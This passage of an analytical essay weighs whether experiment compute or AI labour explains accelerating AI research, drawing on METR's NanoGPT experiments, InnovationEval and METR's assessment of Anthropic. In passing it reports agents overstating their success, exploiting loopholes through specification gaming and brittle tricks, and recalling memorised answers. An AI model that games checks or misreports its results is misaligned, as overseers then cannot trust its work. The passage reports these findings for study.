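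The size of the test environments largely determines how much compute such a search needs. An earlier Google Research project, *Evolving Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, found good learning rules after 20,000 to 50,000 random changes to existing programs. The search took about three days on ordinary processors because the training environments were simple. The same number of trials at the scale of OpenAI's small Dota tests would have used 4 × 10^24 to 10^25 FLOP, at least 57 times the compute used to train OpenAI Five.

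### Rediscovering a human training method

A harder test is whether an AI system can find an important idea by itself. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) reports early results from InnovationEval, which Epoch AI designed to test this. Agents have to find a training method that improves a model as much as the method in a recent paper by human researchers, which the agents have never seen.

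The human method was Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), in which a model teaches itself from its previous mistakes. The agents' best result was 15% of SDPO's gain, even though they ran experiments with thousands of dollars' worth of GPU time.

SDPO shows that a much larger gain was available. The agents probably had enough compute to try a method of that kind, and if so, a better idea would have helped them far more than extra chips. More compute could still have helped by letting them make more guesses.

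Epoch chose a method that had already succeeded, which biases the comparison against the agents because many human researchers with similar budgets presumably found nothing worth publishing. A fairer test would give people the same problem and budget without telling them the answer. SDPO is also only one innovation, and agents might do better at rediscovering others.

Owen and Bye subtitled their article "Not yet, but it will claim otherwise". If agents overstate their success, a company has to use some of its experiment compute to check their claims.

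### What people found in the NanoGPT speedrun

The NanoGPT speedrun shows more clearly how people and agents use compute. Entrants in this public contest train a small language model to a fixed prediction error as fast as possible on eight H100 chips. The model had about 124 million parameters when the contest began. Between May 2024 and March 2026, 36 contributors set 77 records and cut the training time from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes.

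In *Evidence on AI R&D Progress from NanoGPT*, METR (2026) classified every record by the depth and origin of its main idea, with help from an AI coding assistant. Shallow and moderate ideas together made training about 21 times faster. One of them amounted to adopting a newly released software library and gave a 30% speedup. Deeper ideas contributed the remaining factor of about 1.5.

| Origin of the idea | Combined speedup |
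|---|---|
| Imported from existing research or software | 6.7 times |
| Adapted from existing work | 3.0 times |
| Invented for the contest | 1.6 times |

On a logarithmic scale, inventions account for only about a seventh of the progress. But contest results understate the value of ideas that are useful elsewhere. Muon, a new rule for adjusting a network during training, first appeared in the third record, and developers later used it in much larger models, including Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5. Muon shows that a small experiment can reveal an idea that works at scale, although METR warns that other tricks from the contest may not carry over.

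Four of the 77 records credit an AI agent alongside a person. METR rated all four ideas shallow or moderate and classed them as imported or adapted. In one case, an agent noticed that the compiled code was ignoring a setting, a bug people had missed for months. Four randomly chosen recent human records would look much the same, so METR does not conclude that agents have shallower ideas than people. The agents' developers did not disclose how much compute they used or how many attempts failed, so the records alone don't show whether the ideas came from insight or a long search.

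### Putting people, agents and experiments on one scale

In July 2026, METR ran its own agents on the contest and recorded what they spent. METR (2026) summarises the results with an "expenditure horizon", the budget at which an agent and a person would achieve the same improvement. The agent would achieve more than the person on a smaller budget and less on a larger one.

Suppose people need $2,500 for each 1% speedup. An agent finds a 1% speedup with its first $1,000, reaches 1.2% after $3,000 and then finds almost nothing more. A person would reach only 0.4% with $1,000 but would match the agent's 1.2% at $3,000, so the expenditure horizon is $3,000. With $10,000, the person would reach 4%, while the agent would still be at about 1.2%.

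The agent's budget covers both running the model and running its experiments. Leaving out the experiments would make an agent look efficient even if it needed a huge number of them to find anything.

METR estimated the cost of human labor in two ways. Two leading contributors said they had spent about 142 hours on six records that together improved the speed by 9.8%, or roughly 14 hours for each 1%. A language model also estimated the hours behind every record, and METR scaled up the model's estimates because they were too low for those six. The adjusted figure was about 16 hours for each 1%, or $2,400 at $150 an hour, which METR rounded to $2,500. Neither method fully counts background reading and discussion, so the true cost could be much higher.

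METR then ran six models as autonomous agents, each with 32 H100 chips, up to $10,000 and five days. The agents started from the 78th record, which had a training time of about 86 seconds. METR reran each solution more than 40 times because timings vary between runs.

The apparent gains from two older models, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, disappeared in these reruns, so their horizons were zero. The other four models had horizons between $600 and $3,300. The table shows the results for the two strongest models under different assumptions about the human cost.

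| | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmed speedup | About 1.5% | About 1% |
| Horizon if people need $1,000 per 1% | $120 | $160 |
| Horizon if people need $2,500 per 1% | $3,300 | $2,300 |
| Horizon if people need $10,000 per 1% | $14,400 | $9,400 |

The horizon depends heavily on the least certain number in the calculation. The confirmed speedups, which don't depend on that number, are small. METR estimates that people put about $250,000 worth of work into the contest over two years, and each agent achieved about as much as one or two typical human records.

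METR discarded a set of earlier runs that started from the 12th record. In those runs, one model wrote that it would apply "known speedrun improvements" and named a technique from a later record. An agent that remembers the answer can seem insightful while needing hardly any experiments, so results on older problems can make automated researchers look much less dependent on compute than they are.

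### Did the agents need more compute or better ideas?

Experiments accounted for about 70–90% of the cost of most runs, or $7,000 to $9,000 of a $10,000 run. The two human contributors set 25 records between them, and each spent only about $3,000 to $4,000 on GPUs for all their records. They usually tested ideas on a single chip and moved to eight for the final trials. One told METR, "The bottleneck was ideas, not compute."

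The agents' solutions support that view. GPT-5.5 produced about 650 variants, many of them different combinations of the same few settings. The contest's maintainer described the agents' changes as "mostly fiddling with knobs" and thought they would help other models less than typical human contributions would. He would have accepted changes that accounted for about 60% of Opus 4.8's speedup and half of GPT-5.5's. Most of the other changes were brittle tricks, such as freezing part of the network just before it reached the target.

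One of the better ideas came from GPT-5.5, which examined how long each training step took and then redesigned how the program loaded its data, saving about 0.4%. The maintainer called this the "coolest one". It is a small example of insight saving compute, because an agent that finds the slow step by reading its logs needs fewer tests than one that changes settings at random.

Running many trials also produces false discoveries. Suppose 650 variants are all equally fast, and random variation in the timings has a standard deviation of 0.2%. The variant with the best measured time would still appear to beat the average by about 0.6%, a large part of the improvement the best agents achieved. Rerunning the promising variants corrects this error but takes more compute.

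The stronger models' speedup grew by similar amounts each time spending doubled, so each further gain cost more than the last. METR thinks a more efficient setup would lower the cost of experiments without raising the maximum speedup much.

*An apple picking model for AI R&D*, an earlier METR note, offers an explanation. Agents can find only certain kinds of improvement, like pickers who can reach only the lower branches. They find those improvements quickly, leaving little for a second agent of the same kind. People work more slowly but can find improvements that the agents can't. If this model is right, even a company with plenty of experiment compute would gain little by adding copies of the same agent. It would need agents that can find other kinds of improvement.

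More compute did make the agents work faster, even though they were short of good ideas. In earlier trials, METR gave each agent eight chips. With 32, agents spent less time waiting for results and used up their thinking budget about twice as fast. METR's impression was that they also tried slightly more ambitious experiments.

None of this measures how easily labour can replace experiment compute (σ), because spending on thinking and on experiments rose together in METR's runs.

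### Better models and larger budgets

METR's results may already be out of date. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric...* points out that METR did not test newer models such as Claude Opus 5 and Claude Fable 5.

A smaller contest suggests that newer models could do better. Entrants try to train an image classifier to 94% accuracy on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images, in the shortest time. *Fable is SOTA at CIFAR speedrun and specification gaming* compared three models, giving each five attempts of up to 100 million tokens. Fable 5 beat the existing record of 1.98 seconds on one chip, but Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 did not. Since all three had the same token limit, the difference probably came from the quality of their research. The "specification gaming" in the title means exploiting loopholes in the rules, so such results need careful checking. A shortage of compute is also unlikely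 to matter much when a training run takes two seconds.

Plain search can also find improvements when tests are short. *An apple picking model for AI R&D* describes an agent that the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy ran on his small language-model project. In about two days, it tried around 700 changes and found about 20 that worked together, which cut the time to reach GPT-2's level by about 11%. Only one change in 35 helped, but that was good enough at about 15 trials an hour. If each test had cost $10,000, the same search would have cost $7 million.

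The strongest evidence that an agent can save experiment compute comes from Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Its researchers gave an agent 11,000 H100-hours to find the best mixture of training data for a model that handles images and text. The model's average test score was 62.8% with the agent's mixture, up from 58.8% with the best human mixture. Hugging Face had chosen the human mixture after more than 200,000 H100-hours of comparisons and experiments, about 18 times the compute the agent was given.

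But the agent started with the results of the human project, so it benefited from some of the 200,000 hours. Besides tuning the human mixture, it ran experiments to challenge the researchers' earlier conclusions and found flaws in the benchmarks. Its success probably came from both insight and many trials, and comparing it with a simple automated search on the same budget would help separate the two.

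Even this search, which used comparatively little compute, used a lot by the standards of poker AI. If the chips ran at a quarter of full speed, 11,000 H100-hours would be about 10^22 FLOP, or 2,200 to 22,000 times the compute used to train Pluribus.

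## Is research compute limiting the speed-up inside AI companies?

Since October 2025, Anthropic's models have improved about twice as fast as before, probably in large part because of the company's own use of AI. Published evidence doesn't show how many more experiments Anthropic had to run to reach that pace, but it had more chips to run them on, since its spending on compute has been growing about fourfold a year. AI assistance might therefore speed up progress much less at a company whose supply of chips had stopped growing.

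### What METR found at Anthropic

The best outside evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, METR had access to internal data for about eleven weeks, ending in late October. The blogger thezvi quotes the main findings in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement). METR saw test scores for unreleased models, training compute figures and staff surveys, and it held about 15 interviews.

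METR found that scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). Taking other evidence into account, METR thinks Anthropic's models are improving at about twice their earlier rate on well-specified tasks, though it would not be surprised by 1.3 or 3 times.

This estimate relies partly on internal models that outsiders can't test. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that Anthropic finished training three of them between July and October. Thezvi notes that a sceptic looking only at public models could see a single jump when Anthropic introduced Claude Mythos and otherwise no change in the rate of progress. The internal models make that position harder to defend.

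METR also lists ways it could be wrong, according to *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, an unofficial German translation from uncutnews.ch. The index concentrates on tasks whose answers can be checked. Anthropic's progress between 2023 and 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make the recent speedup look larger. However, some growth rates have risen again recently, and the index has sometimes understated gains in real-world usefulness.

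According to Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, METR's best guess is that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. Hiring, new data or a research breakthrough may have started the speedup, but METR doubts they can explain why it has lasted.

Readers have to take the 80% figure largely on trust, because Anthropic, which had the right to redact the report, removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but argued that revealing what drives the speedup would help other developers go faster too.

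### What METR concluded about compute

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It also saw no evidence of a bottleneck that would prevent further progress in the next 12 months, whether in experiment compute, training compute, data or algorithms. It has little confidence in the second conclusion, because its understanding of the bottlenecks changed several times as Anthropic provided more detail.

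Rodriguez says the first finding rules out "more computing power", but METR's statement covers only training compute. If Anthropic's main training runs had kept growing at their usual rate while the number of experiments tripled, experiment compute could explain the faster progress even though training compute could not.

Experiment compute may have contributed substantially to progress even if it wasn't a bottleneck. A company that keeps buying chips may always have enough compute for its next experiment, so an investigator would find no bottleneck even though progress would slow if the company stopped adding chips. METR also asked what would happen at a company that expects to keep growing, rather than at one with fixed hardware.

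Some of Anthropic's staff see compute as a constraint. Barlark's *Anthropic's Acceleration Had a GPU Budget* (2026), an article written by an AI system, quotes one researcher as "now only bottlenecked on ideas & compute, no longer bottlenecked on code". Another describes trying ten ideas to see which work, and testing each one takes chips.

### Dividing the credit between AI and research compute

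Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that METR gave AI too much of the credit. He uses a formula from Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research:

pace of software progress ∝ (research labour)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45

This is the production function discussed earlier, with σ equal to 1. Suppose AI doubles the amount of work Anthropic's researchers can do. If research compute stays the same, progress becomes 2^0.55 = 1.46 times faster. But each additional chip is also worth 1.46 times as much to the company, because the researchers have more ideas to test on it. If chips cost the same as before, Anthropic should keep adding them until research compute has doubled too. That makes progress another 2^0.45 = 1.37 times faster, for a total speedup of 2.

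On a logarithmic scale, AI accounts for 55% of this speedup and research compute for 45%. If the same split applies to METR's 80%, AI accounts for 44% of the whole acceleration, research compute for 36% and other causes for the remaining 20%. If the total speedup is exactly twofold, it is the product of a 1.36-fold speedup from AI, a 1.28-fold speedup from research compute and a 1.15-fold speedup from everything else.

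Tadepalli inferred how much Anthropic's research compute grew from the company's incentives, rather than observing it. The inference is plausible. In this example, research compute would have to be about 1.74 times what it would have been without AI, and Anthropic's spending on compute ordinarily grows by that factor in about five months. The company could also have moved chips from other work, since it runs them as "one fungible pool of compute", according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic says Claude Mythos slashed software work to onboard AMD GPUs*.

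### How much depends on the assumptions?

The table shows AI's share of the total acceleration under different weights. In the middle column, research compute grows by the same factor as research labour. In the last column, it grows by only the square root of that factor, so if AI quadruples research labour, the company doubles its research compute.

| Weight on labour | AI's share if compute keeps up | AI's share if compute lags |
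|---|---|---|
| 0.33 | 27% | 40% |
| 0.50 | 40% | 53% |
| 0.55 (Greenblatt) | 44% | 57% |
| 0.75 | 60% | 69% |
| 0.90 | 72% | 76% |

With Greenblatt's weights, AI's share is below half only if Anthropic made most of the adjustment that Tadepalli expects. If compute kept up fully, the share would be below half for any labour weight under 0.625.

The little evidence there is on the weights suggests that 0.55 may be too high for labour, which would strengthen Tadepalli's case. Ho and Whitfill's guess about company spending gives labour a weight of about a third. A survey in OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) allows another rough estimate. OpenAI asked its researchers what they would trade to keep their best coding agents for three months. The median answer was 30% of their team's compute or, in a separate question, 40% of its staff. If those two losses would do equal damage, then

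0.7^(weight on compute) = 0.6^(weight on labour)

and the weight on labour comes to about 0.41. Two medians from one company are thin evidence, though, and a team that lost 30% of its compute for three months could put off its largest experiments.

The price of chips matters at least as much as the weights. Anthropic has to buy extra research compute or take it from training and paying customers, so each addition probably costs more than the last. With Greenblatt's weights, AI's share would return to half if each doubling of research compute raised the cost of the next chip by 15%. For AI to account for 80% of the joint effect of AI and research compute, the cost would have to rise by a factor of about 2.4 with each doubling (Barlark gives Tadepalli's own figure as about 2.5). Even then, AI would account for only 64% of the total acceleration, because METR attributes a fifth of it to other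 causes. So Tadepalli's claim that AI's share is below half is fragile, but his case that it is well below 80% is stronger.

His calculation also assumes that METR's 80% includes the effect of extra research compute. If METR had already counted that effect among the other causes, he would be subtracting it twice. According to Barlark, Tadepalli's charitable explanation is that METR credited AI with this effect because the extra compute became useful only once AI was producing more to test.

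If so, METR and Tadepalli could both be right. METR's figure would measure how much of the acceleration would disappear without AI, including the part that came from experiments AI made worth running. Tadepalli's measures how much AI would have contributed if research compute had followed its earlier trend, which is closer to what matters for a software-only takeoff.

### How much faster are the researchers working?

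If research compute did not grow unusually fast, AI must have made Anthropic's researchers far more productive. Cotra (2026) estimates by how much in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. She works at METR but took no part in the assessment and did not see the unredacted report.

A model's capability depends on its training compute and its algorithms. Suppose each used to contribute one unit of progress a year. If total progress has doubled from two units to four, and training compute still contributes one, algorithms must now contribute three. Cotra allows for different starting shares and for uncertainty about the size of the speedup, and concludes that algorithms must be improving two to three times as fast as before.

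If labour and experiment compute matter equally in finding those improvements, and only labour has increased faster than usual, the speedup in labour must be the square of the speedup in algorithms, or four to nine times. Faster progress also uses up the easier ideas sooner. Allowing for this, Cotra suggests that researchers may now need to be about ten times as productive as they would be without AI. She means doing everything ten times faster, which is worth more than having ten times as many people.

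Similarly, Anthropic staff using the company's most capable internal model said they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, according to The Indian Express. That was double what they had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. The figure comes from interviews and informal polls on Slack, and METR considers such reports hard to interpret.

Other evidence points to smaller gains. Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. METR's Thomas Kwa (2026) calculates that coding agents alone must have made researchers more than twice as productive, provided the new code is as good and as concise as the old. He says some of his colleagues disagree with his modelling. Some researchers at OpenAI would give up 40% of their staff to keep their agents, which implies that the agents make each person only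 about 1.7 times as productive.

These lower figures fit Tadepalli's account better. If research compute grew along with research labour, a two- or threefold gain in productivity would be enough to produce the acceleration Cotra describes. Reliable productivity measurements would therefore help show whether Anthropic also needed much more experiment compute. In Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Greenblatt explains what such measurements should capture. He takes a fourfold gain to mean that Anthropic would be just as happy if its technical staff had no AI but could do four hours of work in every hour. He thought a gain that large was very unlikely at the time.

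### What would happen if the hardware stopped growing?

In the example with two units of progress a year, AI and extra experiment compute raised the total to four. If training compute then stopped growing, progress would fall to three units a year, or 1.5 times the old pace. But if the gain in algorithms also depended on extra experiment compute in the way Tadepalli assumes, AI alone would have raised the contribution from algorithms to only 3^0.55 = 1.83 units. Total progress would then be slightly below the old pace of two, even though AI had made the researchers three times as productive.

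This still assumes that experiment compute keeps growing at its usual rate. That growth has been important to AI research because ideas get harder to find. Ho and Whitfill's figures for OpenAI imply that its staff grew about 2.3-fold a year and its compute about 3.7-fold. With Greenblatt's weights, compute accounted for 56% of the growth in research effort. If compute stopped growing, research labour would have to grow about 6.8-fold a year to maintain the old rate of progress. AI might provide that growth for a while, if the self-reported doubling within a few months is anywhere near right.

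Automated labour also needs chips. In October, OpenAI's median researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day at the company's list prices, 62% more than in September. Researchers at the 90th percentile used $23,000 a day. If the number of chips were fixed, growth like this would soon leave fewer for experiments or training.

Anthropic has not been in that position. Josh You estimates in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that it spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Some of that growth may result from better AI. Todd (2026) points out in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that more revenue gives AI companies more money for compute. If better models bring in more money for chips, and those chips produce better models, progress can accelerate without a software-only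 takeoff.

AI can also make more hardware usable. Anthropic told investors that Claude Mythos Preview took about three days to do the software work needed to run one of its models on AMD's chips, though only for processing prompts. Such work used to take 6 to 12 months. Anthropic now has an agreement for up to 2 gigawatts of AMD hardware. Automated labour did relieve a compute shortage here, but it did so by letting the company use more chips.

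Even if research compute had grown only at its usual rate, the acceleration so far would not rule out a low ceiling on research speed. Suppose AI has made researchers ten times as productive. If labor and compute have equal weights, research effort would be 3.2 times as high when the elasticity of substitution between them (σ) is 1, and 2.5 times as high when σ is 0.71. METR's estimates are too uncertain to distinguish between these two increases, although only the lower σ implies a ceiling.

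### What the companies have not reported

The most useful missing figure is how fast Anthropic's research compute grew before and after October 2025. If that growth did not speed up, Tadepalli's explanation fails, and the acceleration is good evidence that labour can replace a lot of experiment compute. If compute grew much faster after that date, AI probably contributed less to the acceleration than METR's 80% suggests. METR saw detailed figures on training compute, but its published conclusions don't include this comparison.

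Sarma and colleagues at RAND, a research organisation, found a gap in reporting on compute for AI-directed experiments, and newer company publications fill only part of it. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that companies report how they allocate compute, and gives a snapshot of Anthropic's own allocation. A snapshot can't show whether growth in research compute sped up along with progress. That would take a series of figures that starts before October 2025 and separates compute for experiments from compute for main training runs and for running automated researchers.

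OpenAI's latest report, which runs to October 2026, concentrates on coding agents more than on other inputs to research. Its agents' estimated success rate on research tasks that would take a person two to four hours rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. The agents were much better at monitoring training runs (79%) than at launching them (35%). These figures show how much research labour AI can supply, but not how much compute that labour needs for experiments.

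*AI #196*, by thezvi, reports that OpenAI has also published data on how its pretraining has improved over time. The measure is perplexity, which falls as a model gets better at predicting text. Perplexity also falls with more training compute, so outsiders would need to know how much compute went into each model to work out the effect of better algorithms.

How much of the speedup comes from AI rather than compute matters for Anthropic's own safety rules. Cotra explains that the company's Responsible Scaling Policy sets a threshold for dramatically accelerated progress. Progress must be twice as fast as its best sustained rate before AI contributed much, and AI must be a plausible cause, as opposed to faster growth in compute or other inputs. Cotra thinks Anthropic has already crossed this threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026)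 calls it plausible that the models Anthropic had in mid-July had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold, although it agrees that the risk of catastrophe from them was low. If research compute explains much of the speedup, Anthropic would have a stronger argument that it had not yet reached the threshold Cotra describes.
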